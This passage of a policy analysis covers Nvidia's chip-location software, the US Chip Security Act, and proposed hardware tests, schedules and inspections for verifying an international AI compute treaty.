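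Political pressure then rose sharply. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation for possible chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and a week later the company announced that it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

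The rule applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out computing for AI. The tool is meant to confirm the identity and location of their chips during US Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer. But it has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia's strongest sanction would presumably be to stop selling to that provider.

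Nvidia also changed its position on remote access to chips. In early November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) cited a report that the company was among the strongest opponents of curbs on Chinese firms renting American chips abroad. By the end of the month, according to CBS News, Nvidia was promising to follow new Commerce Department rules on such access and backing legislation to give those rules a firmer legal basis.

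### What Huang told the Senate

Huang testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips there, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026) reports that he blamed the smuggling on leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said it had found no proof that Megaspeed had diverted any.

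Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as technology that would help detect and prevent smuggling. But he also said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). News reports of the hearing mention no position from him on the Chip Security Act. His most general commitment was that Nvidia's job is to "comply fully" with the policy the government sets, according to the Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

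That promise covers whatever rules exist, but Nvidia also tries to influence them. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks said the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips.

Tracking software is limited because signal checks don't work on boxed chips, and Huang said that data centres often keep computers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. When Nvidia tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections. Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was hiding some boxes, according to Huang's testimony in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia needed Megaspeed's permission to find out whether the boxed chips were there.

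### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill.

On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to keep the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to people familiar with the talks. The bill had not become law as of 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances are good.

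The Act has become much easier for chipmakers to accept since 2025. The table compares the original design, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes it, with a June 2026 version by Bill Huizenga, one of the Act's sponsors (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The final text may differ, but Eastland reports that the three chip bills in the package changed very little.

| | Original bill, May 2025 | Text of June 2026 |
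|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| What exporters must have | Location verification | A reliable way to tell whether a chip has gone to a country of concern |
| Features to study for later | Protection against tampering; slowing a chip down | Protection against tampering |
| Kill switches | Not ruled out | Nothing directs the government to require them |

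Under the June 2026 text, exporters could use signal checks, regular audits at the customer's site, or a trusted company's statement that all its chips are accounted for. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could therefore vouch for its own chips if its controls satisfied the Commerce Department. The text doesn't direct the department to require physical hardware changes for location checks, or to apply any of the rules to chips inside the United States.

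If the Act becomes law at the end of December 2026 with the June deadlines, the first requirement would be due a year later. The Commerce Department would assess stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could then take up to two years to require them, so protection against tampering might not be mandatory until the end of 2030. The department could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage against foreign chips that the law doesn't cover.

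In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the government would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, costing $12 million up to 2031, and that private companies would spend less than $214 million a year. The second estimate covers only requests for information. It leaves out what Nvidia would spend to build or run the checks, because the office doesn't count conditions attached to an export licence.

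### The industry's objection and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents companies including Nvidia and AMD, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, objected to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", according to DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*. He also warned that rushed, costly features could undermine trust abroad in American chips.

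"Untested" is a reasonable complaint if it means untested against someone trying to cheat. Demonstrations on H100s with a cooperative owner show that the method works, but they don't show that it resists an operator who has copied a key. The industry wanted a review of feasibility and standards before any law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, considers a demand for validation at global scale circular, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. A gradual rollout would address much of both concerns. Fleet Intelligence already reaches more than 100,000 GPUs and could serve as the first stage if outsiders were allowed to attack it.

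The "potentially infeasible" objection is much less convincing. By March 2026 Nvidia had confirmed that it had location software, and the version of the Act that the House committee approved that month also allowed audits and written statements, which require nothing on the chip.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, former physicist and co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's own staff were more confident than the SIA. He says they told him in technical discussions that of course the company could meet the requirements, but concedes that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia has not confirmed his account, which conflicts with what the former congressional staff told Semafor, and Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical. Nvidia's engineers and lobbyists may have given different answers, but no public document settles the question. The software Nvidia released in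 May 2026 is better evidence of what the company can do than either account.

Some companies support the Act because it would create work for them. GeoComply, which sells location checks, signed a letter supporting it, according to NBC News.

### AMD, Intel, Google and Huawei

The other large chipmakers appear to have made no public commitment of their own on treaty verification. AMD's position on the Act is known mainly through the SIA. For a treaty, AMD and Intel would both have to design their chips to resist physical attacks they now exclude from their threat models, and neither has said it would.

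Google has a different incentive because it operates many of its own accelerators. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracked the location of its chips across its data centres for security, though the company didn't respond to a request for comment. If they are right, a company will pay for tracking that protects its own property.

If American chips carried trackers and Huawei's did not, buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei. Transformer reported this concern in 2025, when Huawei's products were still well behind. The Act would widen this difference in tracking, whereas a treaty that imposed the same checks on both countries' chips would remove it. The concern is therefore a better argument against a national law than against a treaty.

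The Chinese government's suspicion would be harder to overcome. Beijing has repeatedly denounced the Act and two related export bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons. Nvidia's assurances do little to reduce that suspicion, because a state can't confirm from a company's statement that a chip has no backdoor. The suspicion affects Nvidia's sales less than it once did, since the company now tells investors to expect no revenue from China. But it would matter a great deal in a treaty, because Chinese engineers would have to accept the evidence these chips produce.

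### From location checks to treaty features

Nvidia went from saying that it couldn't track its chips to releasing tracking software in about a year, so governments should treat its next claim of impossibility with some scepticism. They shouldn't dismiss such claims altogether, because a location check uses a key that the chip already has, while a counter that the chip's owner can't reset may need new circuits and years of design.

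The concession is weaker evidence of what Nvidia would build willingly. Nvidia kept the tool optional until three days before its chief executive faced a public hearing on smuggling. The tool also helps the government that regulates Nvidia monitor customers in other countries. Under a treaty, Nvidia might have to help Chinese inspectors check accelerators in American data centres, whose owners are among its biggest customers. Neither the Act nor Nvidia's new policy requires anything like this.

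Lawmakers have also moved away from checking what a chip is computing, the feature a treaty needs most. The July 2025 draft, which shows old and new wording together, mentions "workload verification methods" for this, but Huizenga's June 2026 text no longer does. A verifier who knew only the location of every accelerator in a data centre would not know whether they had trained an illegal model.

A legal requirement on every manufacturer would probably move chipmakers more than an appeal to their sense of responsibility. Nvidia has promised to obey whatever rules the government sets, and under a universal requirement no company would lose sales to a competitor that leaves the required feature out. Governments could make the requirement easier to accept by paying for the extra design work, protecting companies from claims when the feature fails, and allowing more exports of chips that have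 it.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. According to Infobae, it would require each advanced processor to confirm that it has a valid licence before going online. This is close to the firmware lock that Petrie proposed, and it would restrict what customers can do with chips they have bought. If Nvidia's engineers helped to draft a workable version, that would be much better evidence that the company is willing to build treaty features than its decision to track chips abroad.

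## Which milestones would make a treaty verifiable

A chip that needs a valid licence to run, as Foster's planned bill would require, could support the most demanding promise in an AI treaty. States could make easier promises sooner. Most proposals come down to four clauses, listed here from easiest to hardest to verify:

1. Declared chips stay where they are.
2. No declared site runs training above a limit.
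3. Only approved models run, and only for approved uses.
4. The chip itself refuses forbidden work.

### A test for each clause

Each clause needs several mechanisms and is only as verifiable as the weakest of them, so the milestone that matters is that mechanism passing its test. Engineers can't decide alone how many errors are acceptable. During the test-ban talks of 1963, the rival figures for inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The pass marks in the table below are illustrative and don't come from a published standard.

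A monitoring system that catches only 90 per cent of violations has about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of finding all 30 that a red team hides from it. Finding all 30 is therefore fairly good evidence of a detection rate above 90 per cent, which is about what a treaty on frontier AI might need. False alarms have to be rarer than missed violations, so showing that they are rare enough takes more trials. According to the sampling table in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, 300 faultless checks show with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below 1 per cent.

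| Clause | Mechanisms needed | Weakest today | Test | Who attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips stay put | Register, inspectors, cameras, signal checks | Proof that a signature comes from the chip in the rack | Attackers swap 100 of 10,000 accelerators for look-alikes with copied keys. Inspectors notice in 30 trials out of 30 | Verifier's laboratory |
| 2. No training above a limit | Taps or slow links, power meters, recomputation | Replay of training | 13 groups of 256 accelerators run for six months. The verifier finds all 30 hidden training jobs and has no unexplained alarm in 300 honest weeks | Verifier's laboratory hides jobs; prover's looks for leaks |
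| 3. Approved models and uses only | The same, plus an auditing environment and AI inspectors | Judging what an answer is for | The verifier checks 3,000 requests a day, finds forbidden work in 0.1 per cent of requests within a week, and raises at most one false alarm a month | The same two, with help from AI companies |
| 4. Chip refuses forbidden work | Licence, meter, guarantee processor or security blocks, enclosure | Protection against a state that owns the chip | 3,000 devices run for a year. Nobody gets unlicensed work out of one, and fewer than 0.1 per cent fail by mistake | Both states' laboratories |

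The last column matters because a laboratory may hide what it finds. If the prover's engineers discover how to fool a network tap, their government has good reason to keep the method secret and use it later. The verifier's engineers should therefore try to fool the equipment, while the prover's engineers look for ways it could leak secrets. Each side then has a reason to report what it finds.

### Moving chips and hiding training

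The first clause requires inspectors to detect fairly small diversions. A state with a million declared accelerators could remove 1 per cent of them and have 10,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Inspectors who open 500 of the 10,000 accelerators at a site have a better than 99 per cent chance of opening at least one of the 100 look-alikes, so the trial mainly measures whether they recognise it. False alarms do little harm because an inspector can look again. This clause could probably be met first, since Ansari rates inspections as deployable and software for locating chips as near-term.

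The difficulty of verifying the second clause depends on the limit. At the rate assumed earlier, a million accelerators perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations a year. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is 0.08 per cent of that, so a state could break it by diverting 800 accelerators for a year. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is about 8 per cent, so even a power-based estimate with a 5 per cent error might be enough to detect a breach. Choosing the lower cap therefore requires verification about 100 times as sensitive.

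The red team should also be free to split its jobs. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP training run of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory have been disguised as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Those jobs might also run at different sites. In the comments on the system overview, Cankaya suggests treating each site as an island whose traffic the state must fully explain, and randomly sampling the fibre links between sites.

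Replay of training is the weakest mechanism, so Cankaya would start by verifying inference and would audit finished models until training can be checked directly. An operator could then declare that a site only answers users' questions, and any traffic that recomputation couldn't reproduce would trigger an investigation. Sites that train models would need inspectors or slow network links in the meantime.

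The pilot has to be large because the false-alarm test needs 300 honest weeks, which one monitored rack would take almost six years to collect. Thirteen groups running for 26 weeks would provide 338 weeks of data, enough for the honest weeks and 30 weeks with hidden jobs. Those groups would contain about 3,300 accelerators, roughly 200 times as many as Lucid plans to use. The evidence would still be weaker than the number of weeks suggests, because one software bug could affect every group at once.

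A site of 100,000 accelerators has about 390 such groups. If each group raised a false alarm in just under 1 per cent of weeks, the site would have almost four false alarms a week. Only long operation at full scale could show that the rate is much lower. A treaty should probably begin with a trial period in which an alarm leads to an investigation but carries no penalty.

### Forbidden uses and chips that refuse

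The third clause requires checking that a model is on the approved list and that nobody is using it for a forbidden purpose. Checking the list means comparing fingerprints, which the inference tools for the second clause would mostly cover. Identifying a forbidden use requires judgement, and the system overview describes such use as the hardest violation to detect.

It proposes that AI inspectors read the sampled records. In one protocol, the inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much the inspector can leak. The treaty would then need a rule for how to treat "unsure" answers. One commenter objected that a state could violate the treaty so rarely that the alarms would look like the inspector's ordinary mistakes, and the verifier would learn to ignore them.

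This objection is serious, but it applies mainly to false alarms. An inspector can miss most forbidden requests and still be useful. If 0.1 per cent of requests are forbidden and the inspector recognises one in five of those, 3,000 checks a day give about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one within a week. But to keep false alarms to one a month at that rate, the inspector can wrongly flag only one permitted request in 90,000.

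Sampling also can't reliably detect rare uses. A site of 100,000 accelerators might handle 8.5 billion requests a day, and 0.1 per cent of those is 8.5 million. The test is suited to detecting mass fraud or propaganda, but would almost certainly miss a single engineer asking for help with a weapon.

Fear of detection is little help in meeting the fourth clause, because a state that has decided to leave the treaty can attack its chips openly. One repeatable attack is enough to fail the test. Ansari also doubts that Petrie's security blocks can stay as small as planned, since protecting against voltage attacks and against reading secrets from a chip's power use takes extra circuits.

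The 3,000 devices are there to measure how often one fails by accident. If none does in a year, the true annual rate is probably below 0.1 per cent.

### From the laboratory to the data centre

Every mechanism has to go through five steps before it can pass these tests and enter use:

1. A laboratory demonstration shows that the idea works.
2. A pilot in a working data centre shows that it works alongside real customers and ordinary faults.
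3. Hostile testing shows what it takes to defeat it, and the testers publish the results.
4. Joint testing by rival states shows whether each accepts the other's equipment and evidence.
5. Production and installation put it everywhere the treaty applies.

Baker and colleagues list open problems that could serve as milestones for the first step. For network taps, researchers have to use the traffic between accelerators to show that a cluster ran only the declared job. For power meters, they have to predict how much power an efficient version of that job should draw.

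Taps may get through this step fastest. According to Cankaya, participants at the Berkeley workshop became more interested in building taps because small demonstrations made from ordinary parts can be close to what a treaty would need.

As the next two steps, IFP proposes a contest of mock agreements, using clusters of less than 1 megawatt (about 1,000 H100s each), and then a pilot data centre to test whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost. US intelligence agencies would help attack the pilot data centre. IFP expects this stage to take several pilots.

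Nobody has an equally detailed plan for joint testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither Washington nor Beijing has an institution that combines technical skill in testing models with authority over national security. Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work out how to share ways of testing advanced AI systems, according to VOA. This work would concern models rather than hardware, but it could bring together some of the people a hardware test would need.

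Much of this work can overlap. A red team can attack a laboratory prototype and rival engineers can inspect it while others prepare the pilot. Governments can train inspectors and negotiate access at any time. They can also order common parts such as FPGAs and hard drives early, if they accept that a design change may make some of the parts useless.

Final approval can't overlap with design, because both states have to test the version they will install. If a red team finds a flaw, the corrected version has to repeat at least part of the test. Installation also has to wait for permission to enter the sites.

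### Two schedules

The schedules below start in January 2027. The first is for a retrofit that uses taps and recomputation to check inference at declared sites. "Emergency" assumes roughly the political commitment that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Step | Normal pace | Emergency pace | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Months 1–12 | Months 1–4 | Normal: assumed. Emergency: sourced, from Cankaya and colleagues' "few months" of work |
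| Pilot | Months 13–30 | Months 5–10 | Normal: sourced, from Lucid's 18-month plan. Emergency: assumed |
| Hostile testing | Months 22–33 | Months 5–10 | Assumed |
| Joint testing and acceptance | Months 13–48 | Months 5–12 | Normal: sourced, from CORRTEX's three years. Emergency: assumed |
| Production and installation | Months 49–72 | Months 13–18 | Normal: assumed. Emergency: sourced only as a target, "weeks or months" in the system overview |
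| In use | End of 2032 | Mid-2028 | |

At a normal pace, diplomacy takes longer than engineering. Hostile testing ends in month 33, but installation can't start until the two governments accept the results 15 months later. If they refused to look at the equipment until hostile testing was over, installation would end in September 2034.

The emergency schedule leaves almost no room for failure. Testers have six months to find flaws, and engineers have two more to fix them. The schedule also covers only inference, so inspectors would still be supervising most training sites in mid-2028.

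The second schedule is for a new accelerator with a built-in lock. Its chip-design times come from the 42-month schedule used earlier, which is itself an assumption.

| Step | Normal pace | Emergency pace | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration and agreed specification | Months 1–24 | Months 1–6 | Assumed |
| Chip design and first silicon | Months 25–55 | Months 7–28 | Assumed; the emergency version joins a design whose architecture stage is just ending |
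| Pilot, hostile testing and joint testing | Months 56–67 | Months 29–39 | Assumed |
| Production and installation | Months 68–103, to 94 per cent of computing power | Months 40–63, to 84 per cent | Calculated from Epoch AI's sourced growth rate |
| In wide use | July 2035 | March 2032 | |

Testing of finished chips happens late, when changes are expensive. If a red team finds a flaw that firmware can't fix, engineers may have to return to physical design, which adds at least ten months for a new layout and new chips. Attacking an FPGA version during the design stage would catch some flaws earlier, but it can't show how the finished silicon responds to a laser or a change in voltage.

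Both emergency schedules assume that money and political will are available from the first month. If governments wait for a crisis before funding prototypes, they will have to do the laboratory work during it.

### Why the roadmaps disagree

The timelines in the published roadmaps appear to differ by years. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. According to the system overview, deployment should take weeks or months. Ansari repeats an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, followed by four more years for the chips to spread.

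The estimates disagree partly because they start counting at different stages. The "weeks or months" in the system overview is a requirement for deploying hardware that engineers have already validated, so it is comparable only to the last step of the retrofit schedule. The draft itself lists parts that nobody has built. Harack and colleagues also count the time needed to develop the hardware and build a data centre that both sides have verified.

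Harack and colleagues also choose assumptions that make the problem harder. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to regulate. A treaty covering only large commercial sites could be ready sooner. Ansari reports that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, so the assumption about small data centres is reasonable for modest-sized models but remains unproven for the largest.

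A deeper disagreement is whether rival states can ever trust the same chip. The system overview recommends that the field give very low priority to developing such a chip, because nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In its own design, each state checks the work on its own processors. Ansari, by contrast, wants investment in on-chip meters, hardware licences and FlexHEG, because these could eventually do more than outside devices can.

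That choice explains Ansari's deadline, the point at which chip production spreads beyond a few companies. Ansari cites assessments of China's progress that range from "generations behind" in key areas to domestic chips close to matching recent Western designs, so nobody knows when the deadline will arrive. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's chip industry, which would bring the deadline closer.

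This deadline matters less for a retrofit, because a retrofit needs access to data centres but not the cooperation of every chipmaker. Only about 15 engineers work full-time in the field, so it seems better to fund the retrofit first. Meanwhile, chipmakers could reserve space in new designs for a general security module.

### What inspectors could do on day one

If two governments signed a treaty today, they would have to rely on people, cameras and switches to verify it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement of this kind, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten build on that draft's plan to gather chips into monitored facilities.

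Each state would begin by declaring its accelerators and moving those in small sites to larger ones. Inspectors would then count them and install cameras. Groups of accelerators left with only slow links could keep serving users. Operators would switch off whatever the inspectors still couldn't verify, and inspectors would seal the breakers and monitor the meters.

A powered-down accelerator is the easiest kind to verify. It computes nothing, so the verifier doesn't need to see any code, data or model. When many chips are in one building, an operator can also cut the power to all of them from a single point.

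This would satisfy the first clause, as long as inspectors keep checking that nobody removes the idle chips. It would satisfy the second clause by using slow links or shutdown. For the third and fourth clauses, the methods available on day one offer little except shutdown.

At the revenue assumed earlier, shutting down a site of 100,000 accelerators for eight days would cost as much as its four-year verification budget. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

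States could reduce that cost by switching groups of accelerators back on as each mechanism passes its test. For example, once recomputation of inference worked, sites could serve users again while large training clusters stayed off. This would also give the owners of idle accelerators a strong reason to help with testing.

### Why none of this finds a hidden data centre

All four tests and the day-one shutdown apply only to sites the verifier knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* excludes undeclared computing from its scope. When a commenter pointed out the same gap in the system overview, Cankaya agreed that it was very important and said the solutions were more political than technological.

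Public information shows where only some of the world's frontier AI chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15 per cent of the total. That leaves about 17 million chips elsewhere. Most are probably in ordinary commercial sites that Epoch wasn't trying to find, but an illegal training run might need only 10,000 chips.

Tracking new chips from the factory would keep this problem from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored site, verifiers would only have to search for chips made before the treaty. They think this is feasible today because so few factories are involved, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Tracking could start before any of the four tests.

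Intelligence agencies would have to do most of that searching. IFP suggests they combine satellite and infrared images with intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. It is hard to set a pass mark for a search because nobody can count the sites it missed. But friendly governments could set up test sites of known sizes, from a shipping container to a warehouse, and see which ones their partners' agencies find.
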